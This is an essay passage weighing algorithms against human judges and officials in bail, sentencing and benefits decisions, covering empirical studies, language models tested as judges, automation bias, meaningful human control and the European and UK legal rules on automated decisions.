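Judges and principals can be unreliable, biased and unable to explain their decisions, the same faults critics find in risk scores and value-added models. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that we should compare algorithms with the decisions people actually make, not with those of an ideal judge. They add that officials also follow algorithms of a sort, in the form of mental shortcuts and office procedures with well-known flaws.

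That comparison supports a moral argument with four premises:

1. Courts and employers can wrong people through human mistakes and inconsistency as well as through bad software.
2. For some decisions, an algorithm would make fewer serious mistakes than the people who now decide.
3. An institution that could prevent serious mistakes at a reasonable cost should do so unless it has a good reason not to.
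4. Having a person decide is not a good enough reason by itself.

If all four are true, institutions should give algorithms more say in those decisions.

A judge who considers the evidence carefully but detains a harmless man has harmed him, though perhaps not wronged him. The man has a stronger complaint if the court knew of a method that made half as many mistakes and kept the old one out of habit. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) oppose automating judges, but they say in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that refusing to use language software in law could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment from patients.

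### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as which prisoners would violate parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such studies in 2000, mostly from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only eight studies.

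One reason to give algorithms more say is that a formula always gives a fact the same weight, while an expert may take it very seriously one day and overlook it the next. Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But experts tend to make too many exceptions, and they lose more accuracy through the mistaken ones than they gain through the good ones.

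### Bail in New York

Bail is a good test because the decision depends largely on one prediction. New York City's judges were supposed to consider whether a defendant would miss court if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained software to predict this from the city's cases between 2008 and 2013, using only information that judges had at the bail hearing. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the software ranked riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released from this group missed court.

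It is harder to tell whether the software would have done better overall. Records show whether released defendants came back to court, but nobody knows what the detained ones would have done. A judge may have detained someone because of something missing from the records, such as his behaviour in the courtroom. The software might then rate him as safe because the people judges released with similar records did return.

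To avoid guessing how detained defendants would have behaved, the researchers used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 miss court. The software then picks the 100 riskiest of the 900 people the lenient judge released. If 55 of those 100 missed court, detaining them would have left 800 people free and 125 missed appearances, 25 fewer than under the strict judge. The lenient judge released all 900, so the records show which of them missed court.

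Researchers can use the method to identify which additional defendants a lenient judge should have detained, but not to determine which detained defendants a court could safely have released. To estimate the total benefit, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that detained people would have behaved much like released people with similar records. On that assumption, the software could reduce crime, which here means missing court, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. It could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in detention.

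They also built a model that only imitated the judges' usual decisions, and it did better than the judges. This suggests that when judges departed from their usual practice, they were more often reacting to something irrelevant than noticing an important fact the model lacked.

Later work on the same courts found less widespread problems. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure is a minimum, so it does not show that the other judges predict well. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that predicting misconduct is hard even for experienced judges, because people are generally bad at reasoning about probabilities.

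### Judges who disagree with each other

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. One of their main examples is a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges all agreed on whether to send the offender to prison in only three cases. In a fraud case where the average prison term was 8.5 years, one judge proposed a life sentence.

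Noise adds to error in the same way as bias, meaning the distance between the average judgement and the correct one:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is four years. If judges give five years on average, with a standard deviation of two, their average squared error is 1 + 4, or 5. Software that gives every such burglar five years has the same bias but no noise, so its error is 1. The judges' mistakes partly cancel out in the average, but a man who serves two years too many is not compensated by someone else serving two years too few.

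The equation also shows that consistent software can be worse than inconsistent judges. Software that gives every such burglar seven years has no noise, but its error is 9, which is higher than the judges' error.

### Untrained people and COMPAS

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County and guessed which would reoffend within two years. The majority view in groups of 20 people was right about 67 per cent of the time, and COMPAS was right about 65 per cent. Individual participants were right slightly less often than COMPAS.

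The finding that people predicted about as well as COMPAS is embarrassing for the company that sells it, but it doesn't show that people predict as well as formulas in general. Dressel and Farid found that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions also did about as well as COMPAS. A county could publish that formula and calculate the score on paper. Their finding is therefore a better argument against buying secret software than against using statistics.

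The participants also learned after each guess whether it was right, but judges seldom hear what became of the people they sentenced. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in 2020 and got similar results under the same conditions. Without feedback, which is closer to how judges work, people did worse and greatly overestimated the risk when few defendants reoffended. Algorithms also made better use of extra information about each defendant.

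### Language models as judges

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can read the arguments in a case and write an opinion, which a risk score cannot do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and how well the lower court's decision fitted with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. Like law students before it, GPT-4o ignored sympathy and followed precedent, even when instructed to behave more like a judge.

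Posner and Saran later tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. According to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, the model applied the legally correct rule every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time. If the choice is between two states, random guessing would do about as well as the judges did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but the older GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent.

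Posner and Saran defend the judges, arguing that people can depart from a strict rule when it would lead to a bad result. The judges' results give this defence only limited support. Klerman and Spamann ran the original experiment, and their paper *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022) found no evidence that sympathy for either side influenced the judges. The judges may have had some other idea of a fair outcome, or they may have found the law confusing.

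The war crimes case raises a different problem, because the defendant's sympathetic features were legally irrelevant. A judge who is lenient to likeable defendants treats the others more harshly. Mercy requires a reason that a judge could state openly and apply to other defendants, such as a terminal illness. An experiment about sympathy therefore can't show whether a model would recognise such a reason.

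Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to testing this. They compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People weighed the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons made little difference. If a court used such a model, whoever wrote the instructions would decide in advance how merciful to be to every defendant.

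The models varied much less than people did in these experiments, but other tests found them less dependable. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that small changes to the form of a question could produce very different interpretations of the same legal text. Scottish Legal News' *Study* (2026) reported that researchers at two Irish universities found that the quality of the arguments could sway every major model they tested. Good lawyers sway human judges too, so this is a reason to measure the effect on both rather than assume that judges would do better.

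*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. It treats the average as a cautious stand-in for the correct sentence, which nobody knows. This is good evidence that models could reduce noise in sentencing. But if every judge gave an extra year to defendants from one neighbourhood, a model that did the same would look perfectly accurate by this measure. The models in these experiments mostly date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

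### What the algorithm predicts

The evidence that algorithms make fewer mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake. Missing court is easy to record, but the category includes both a man who flees the state and a mother who can't find a babysitter. A judge who releases the mother despite a high score may be making a good decision even if she then misses court. Dressel herself told Yale Scientific that pretrial decisions should not depend on a person's risk at all. On that view, more accurate risk estimates are not a reason to use algorithms in these decisions.

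Sentencing depends less on prediction than bail does. Courts punish people partly to keep them from offending again, and a risk score can help with that. They may also want to deter others, which depends on how other people respond to the sentence, not on how dangerous the defendant is. Courts also want to give offenders what they deserve, but no future event can show that a burglary deserved four years rather than five, so there is no outcome on which to train the software. If a county trains it on past sentences instead, it will reproduce what judges usually do, including any mistakes they usually make.

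An algorithm might still help with these aims by making sentences more consistent. A court that already has a scale for how serious different burglaries are could use software to apply it evenly. The argument for doing so would be equal treatment, and the court would have to defend the scale separately.

### One mistake for everyone

Consistency can also make mistakes harder to correct, because a second hearing helps only if the second decision-maker might decide differently. Suppose each of two judges wrongly refuses to release 10 per cent of harmless defendants, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless defendant who can go before both has a 1 per cent chance of being refused twice. If both judges instead follow software that wrongly refuses the same 10 per cent each time, his chance of being refused twice is 10 per cent.

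Valvoda and colleagues worry that automation would centralise power and make the legal system more brittle. In countries where judges' decisions become precedents, disagreement between courts helps the law develop. A model that always settled a question the same way could preserve a bad rule because no court would depart from it.

A mistake that an algorithm repeats in every case is easier to find and correct than the separate mistakes of many people. If a county discovers that its scoring form gives too many points for an arrest at 16, it can change one line and recalculate everyone's score, but it can't correct 200 judges that way. An algorithm's mistakes get corrected only if someone checks for them, and Houston's school district did not audit its teachers' scores. A court could also guard against shared mistakes by using several models that work differently, but it would lose some consistency.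 In contract law, Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* calls choosing a model a choice among competing philosophies of contract, and recommends checking important advice on more than one model.

### Preferring a less accurate human

The remaining question is whether having a person decide can be worth some loss of accuracy. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the ordinary meaning of a law's words, must accept an AI judge because predictability is the only value behind their theory. A textualist could reply that she follows the words because an elected legislature chose them, and that predictability is only a side benefit. But she would still need to explain why a human judge would be better than a machine that followed those words more faithfully.

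*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that people accept judges' opinions because they represent principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion, whereas a model can produce persuasive text without that reasoning. This is a good reason not to trust a model's opinion just because it reads well, but judges may not always reason that way either. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that judges' published reasons often differ from how they really decide, and that models learn only from the published reasons. He still wants people to make the close calls "so we can argue about it."

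Another argument for human judges doesn't depend on how they think. Valvoda and colleagues note that judges and lawmakers have to live under the rules they make, so they can feel when a rule is unjust. A defendant may reasonably want the judge who imprisons him to be someone who could be imprisoned under the same law. Most judges are unlikely to face a burglary charge, but they know what it would mean to lose a job or be separated from their children.

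How much accuracy people may give up to keep human decisions depends on who suffers from the extra errors. Suppose judges wrongly detain 120 of every 1,000 harmless defendants and software would wrongly detain 115. Defendants could reasonably endorse keeping the judges. But if the software would wrongly detain only 70, keeping the judges sends 50 more harmless people to jail so that everyone can have a human decision, and many of those 50 would have preferred the software.

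A county could let each defendant choose between the algorithm and a judge, but defendants would have to choose before they saw their scores. Otherwise, those with low scores would accept them and those with high scores would ask for a judge, who would soon realise that anyone who came before her had probably scored badly, even if she never saw the number. The choice would also affect people outside the courtroom, because a less accurate judge may release more people who go on to hurt someone, and the victims would have had no say in who decided.

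## What human control means and whether it works

Few courts let defendants choose between software and a judge. Usually the judge sees the software's score, makes the decision, and is meant to correct the software's mistakes. How well this works depends on what she can change and how she uses the score.

### Five kinds of control

If the imaginary county keeps its ten-point risk form, an officer could approve every rating before it takes effect, override only the few that look wrong, or review a rating only when a defendant appeals. Other people decide what the form predicts, which facts it uses and which scores count as high risk. Someone may also have the power to end its use.

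These powers correct different mistakes. The clerk's error about Dean's job is in one file, so someone has to check that file to find it. If the form gives a fact too many points, the county's managers have to change the form. If the local arrest records are too unreliable to predict crime, the county should withdraw the form.

People can also control a system's rules without controlling its individual decisions. Louisiana's parole board can no longer release a prisoner with a moderate risk score, but the state's legislators, who don't have to meet the prisoner, can still change that rule.

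Reviewing appeals takes less staff time than approving every decision, but it helps only those who appeal. Suppose software wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people, 20 of them appeal, and reviewers correct 10 of those cases. The other 90 refusals stand. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that a slow review may come after the harm is done.

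### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase is supposed to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

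Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A good record does not prove that a system does this. Engineers once trained software to tell wolves from huskies, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software learned to detect the snow. It classified the photographs well but would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A parole score has a similar fault if it stays the same when a prisoner overcomes the addiction behind his crimes.

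Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. She must also understand that others can legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Similarly, a driver may be too drunk to control his car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink.

An accurate speed camera could meet both conditions without anyone approving each fine, as long as an official is accountable for it. The county officer who approved Dean's rating helped meet neither condition, because she knew only his score.

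The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. If Louisiana's legislators wanted to end parole for everyone with a moderate score, regardless of their conduct since conviction, the system follows their reasons exactly. If they wanted to keep only dangerous people in prison, it fails to follow them when a prisoner has become too frail to be dangerous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can use a system for bad ends and still have meaningful control over it.

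### When a reviewer reduces mistakes

A reviewer may correct the software's mistakes, but she may also overturn correct results. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and she corrects 30 per cent of its mistakes and overturns 2 per cent of its correct results. She removes 30 mistakes and adds 18, leaving 88. If better software gets only 20 cases wrong, and she corrects and overturns results at the same rates, she removes six mistakes and adds about 20, leaving about 34.

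She reduces the number of mistakes only if:

share of mistakes corrected ÷ share of correct results overturned > (1 − error rate) ÷ error rate

The right-hand side is 9 for software that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and 49 if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Her ratio is 15 in both cases, so she improves the first system and makes the second worse. This helps explain a basic difficulty Green sees with oversight. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to check the predictions.

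The formula counts all mistakes equally. If wrongly detaining someone is much worse than wrongly releasing him, a reviewer who prevents many wrongful detentions may be worth having even if the total number of mistakes rises.

Reviewers can also agree with a system too often. Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise its results less. They may follow its advice despite contrary evidence, or fail to act because it gave no warning. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants had to identify faulty advice from software that had previously worked well. All of them were complacent to some extent. Green reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

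Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explaining the software's recommendations has not reliably solved the problem either. In some experiments that Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations had no basis in how the software worked.

### What judges do with scores

#### Virginia

Virginia was the first state to include risk assessment in its sentencing guidelines as a way to give the lowest-risk drug and property offenders alternative sentences, according to *Judging Risk*. In the early 2000s, its courts began using one score to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and another to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could depart from the recommendations based on either score.

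*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it.

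Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders eligible for the assessment with those who were not, before and after courts adopted it. For nonviolent offenders, judges shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high scores without reducing the total. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise found no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

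Age is part of the explanation, because young people tend to have higher risk scores but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The nonviolent assessment raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the gap grew by 15 points.

#### Kentucky

In June 2011, a Kentucky law introduced a recommendation that judges not set money bail, which a defendant has to pay to get out of jail, for anyone rated low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to these risk levels. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and high risk started at 14. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points. A missed court date, a previous misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse could add 2 each, for a total of 13. If he also could not show that he had enough money to live on, he got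 1 more point, and the recommendation against money bail no longer applied to him.

In the months before the law, 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32 per cent of those cases (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared how decisions changed in low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, and in high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions not to set money bail became about 50 per cent more common in the cases that gained a recommendation.

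The recommendations did not cause all of this increase, because the law also made judges consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases close to the high-risk cut-off. The method of calculating risk had not changed. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because whoever designed it takes some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. In slides on the study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

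#### A mid-Atlantic city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city who could override a risk assessment. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a strict judge would not look skilled because she released fewer people. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 18 per cent of them miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm also released 800 and the rate was 15.6 per cent, the judge's rate would be 2.4 percentage points worse.

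That was the average gap in the city. Like the New York bail study, Angelova and colleagues' research used differences between strict and lenient judges to account for not knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. They estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70 per cent could have done better by tossing a coin to decide when to override it.

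The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They used the facts in the risk assessment much as their colleagues did, so the difference seems to come from information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave much more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources than the less successful judges, who gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

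#### Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score for pretrial decisions. The preliminary data covered 1,891 cases, and the judge received the score in about half of them. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. A later analysis found that the algorithm's recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge.

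### Why the results differ

Some of these results look contradictory because the researchers made different comparisons. In Virginia and Dane County, they compared judges who had a score with judges who did not. Albright tried to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk level behind it. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone. A county's software might predict better than its judges but still improve few decisions if the judges override it in the wrong cases.

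Judges' incentives also affect whether they follow recommendations. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a person she detained would have been harmless. Kentucky's recommendations made release less risky for judges, which may be why they had such a large effect. Elections can make release riskier. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed.

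Protection from blame may also explain why sentences became shorter on average after Virginia introduced its sex offender score, which was meant to allow longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from political criticism for leniency, although they could not confirm this.

Bail and sentencing decisions also have different aims. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could legally consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct. Sentencing judges also consider blame, so a Virginia judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may have predicted his risk correctly but been lenient for another reason. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that multiple aims make their method hard to apply to sentencing. Their finding is good evidence against many bail overrides, but it does not show that sentencing judges should follow scores.

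### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, 14 stress officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies promise. The policies may therefore do harm, because they make flawed tools seem safe to adopt and shift blame from managers and suppliers to the staff who use them.

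The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When the public worried about it, the agency called the algorithm a mere second opinion that needed human review. An agency that can make both claims may never have to show that either the software or the review works.

Green finds a similar problem in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. If scores may never change a sentence, they can't improve sentencing, and courts have no reason to use them. The court could reply that a score, like a witness's evidence, can change a sentence in some cases without being the only basis for it. That resolves the dilemma in principle, but defendants may still be unable to tell whether a score affected their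 sentences.

Green would rely on institutional oversight instead of individual reviewers. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any human review will work. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If an agency thinks staff must frequently override an algorithm, he says, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

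Some reviewers do help. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also helped. Fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, but they resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, so a court would struggle to identify them without checking their results.

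Better design might help more people review algorithms' recommendations well. Green mentions evidence that people use algorithms better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. Researchers have also designed recommendations on the assumption that people will follow them only when unsure. In an experiment, people with these recommendations made better decisions than either unassisted people or the best algorithm alone.

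Institutional oversight also cannot replace every individual review. A council that approves the county's form in January will not discover in June that a clerk has recorded Dean as unemployed. Green would add important missing factors to the algorithm, but its designers cannot add facts that nobody anticipated. His demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency that cites its reviewers as a safeguard should know how many mistakes they correct and how many they introduce.

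### A right to a human decision

The evidence so far concerns whether people make better decisions. Someone could also claim a right to have a person decide, even if that brought no gain in accuracy. For imprisonment, the argument might go as follows:

1. Before the state imprisons someone, it owes him a real chance to show that his case differs from the ones its rules anticipate.
2. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might make a case different.
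3. An algorithm with fixed criteria cannot take account of facts outside them.
4. The state therefore owes him a decision by a person who can.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for the state to reason about individuals, and harmful effects on others. In most cases, he would instead give people an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

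Huq argues convincingly against a general right to a human decision. A driver does not need an official to consider each parking fine, and an official who decides a hundred cases in a day may listen to nobody and give no useful reasons. Green agrees that such a right may be inadvisable, but he holds that individual justice requires human judgement in decisions that involve ethical and contextual analysis.

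For those decisions, Huq's alternative seems incomplete. Even if Carl's 45 per cent risk of rearrest is perfectly calibrated, the court still has to decide whether that risk justifies imprisoning him, how much punishment his crime deserves and whether his recovery should count in his favour. The argument for a human decision is therefore stronger for sentencing than for a benefit with clear rules.

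The third premise may also become less true. A language model can read a letter about a fact that no form includes, though when Katz and Zamir instructed models to follow the law, the justice of a case had little effect on the models' decisions. If later models could recognise good exceptions, the argument for human decisions would have to rest on something else that a person provides.

### Mercy, listening and answerability

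Human control may be valuable because it leaves room for mercy. Virginia's judges spared many young people who would have gone to jail or prison if the judges had always followed the algorithm. This leniency is defensible if young people deserve less blame, though someone who cares only about reoffending may call it a mistake. But in the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. A court could preserve leniency for young people and reduce this racial disparity by requiring judges to record their reasons and comparing their decisions across cases.

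Being heard by a person is a separate benefit of human control. Louisiana's parole board could ask Alonzo Allen about his risk score, but Calvin Alexander never got a hearing. Even if the board had refused him parole, a hearing would have let Alexander put his case to someone who had to consider it. But the value of a hearing depends on whether his answers could change the result. If the board had to follow the score whatever he said, the hearing would only have concealed how little choice the board had.

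People can also answer for their decisions in a way that software can't. Rubel and colleagues say that if an autopilot steers a ship to safety, we may be impressed or happy, but it would make no sense to respect and admire the algorithm. We hold people responsible as participants in relationships with us. A defendant who is angry about a software error can't resent the software or demand that it justify itself, as he could with a careless judge.

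These benefits do not always require approval in advance. Someone who loses his welfare payments because of a wrong address may need only a quick appeal, if he is still paid while he waits. A prisoner can't get back the months he spent in a cell before his appeal, so the case for a hearing before he is imprisoned is much stronger.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee approve every result. Under European regulators' guidance, however, token review does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information.

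The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. The court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A credit agency therefore cannot escape Article 22 just because someone at a bank formally decides on the loan.

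The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, though stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, but leaves much of what counts as "meaningful" to regulations and guidance.

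Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its results, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. A related article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and start on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

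| | Authority to change the result | Information | Minimum time for each case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, under regulators' guidance | All relevant information, under the same guidance | None |
| UK Act of 2025 | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | Left largely to guidance | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | The system's limits and how to interpret its results | None |

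California's September 2026 law against dismissing employees by AI alone addresses the same problem in the workplace. How well such a ban protects employees depends on whether the manager who confirms a dismissal must examine the evidence independently and can reject the software's recommendation.

Under all of the European and British rules, a reviewer who can only approve results would be inadequate, at least if regulators interpret "meaningful" strictly. But none of the rules sets a minimum time for a review, so an agency could give an official full authority and every relevant document and still expect her to finish 120 cases a day.
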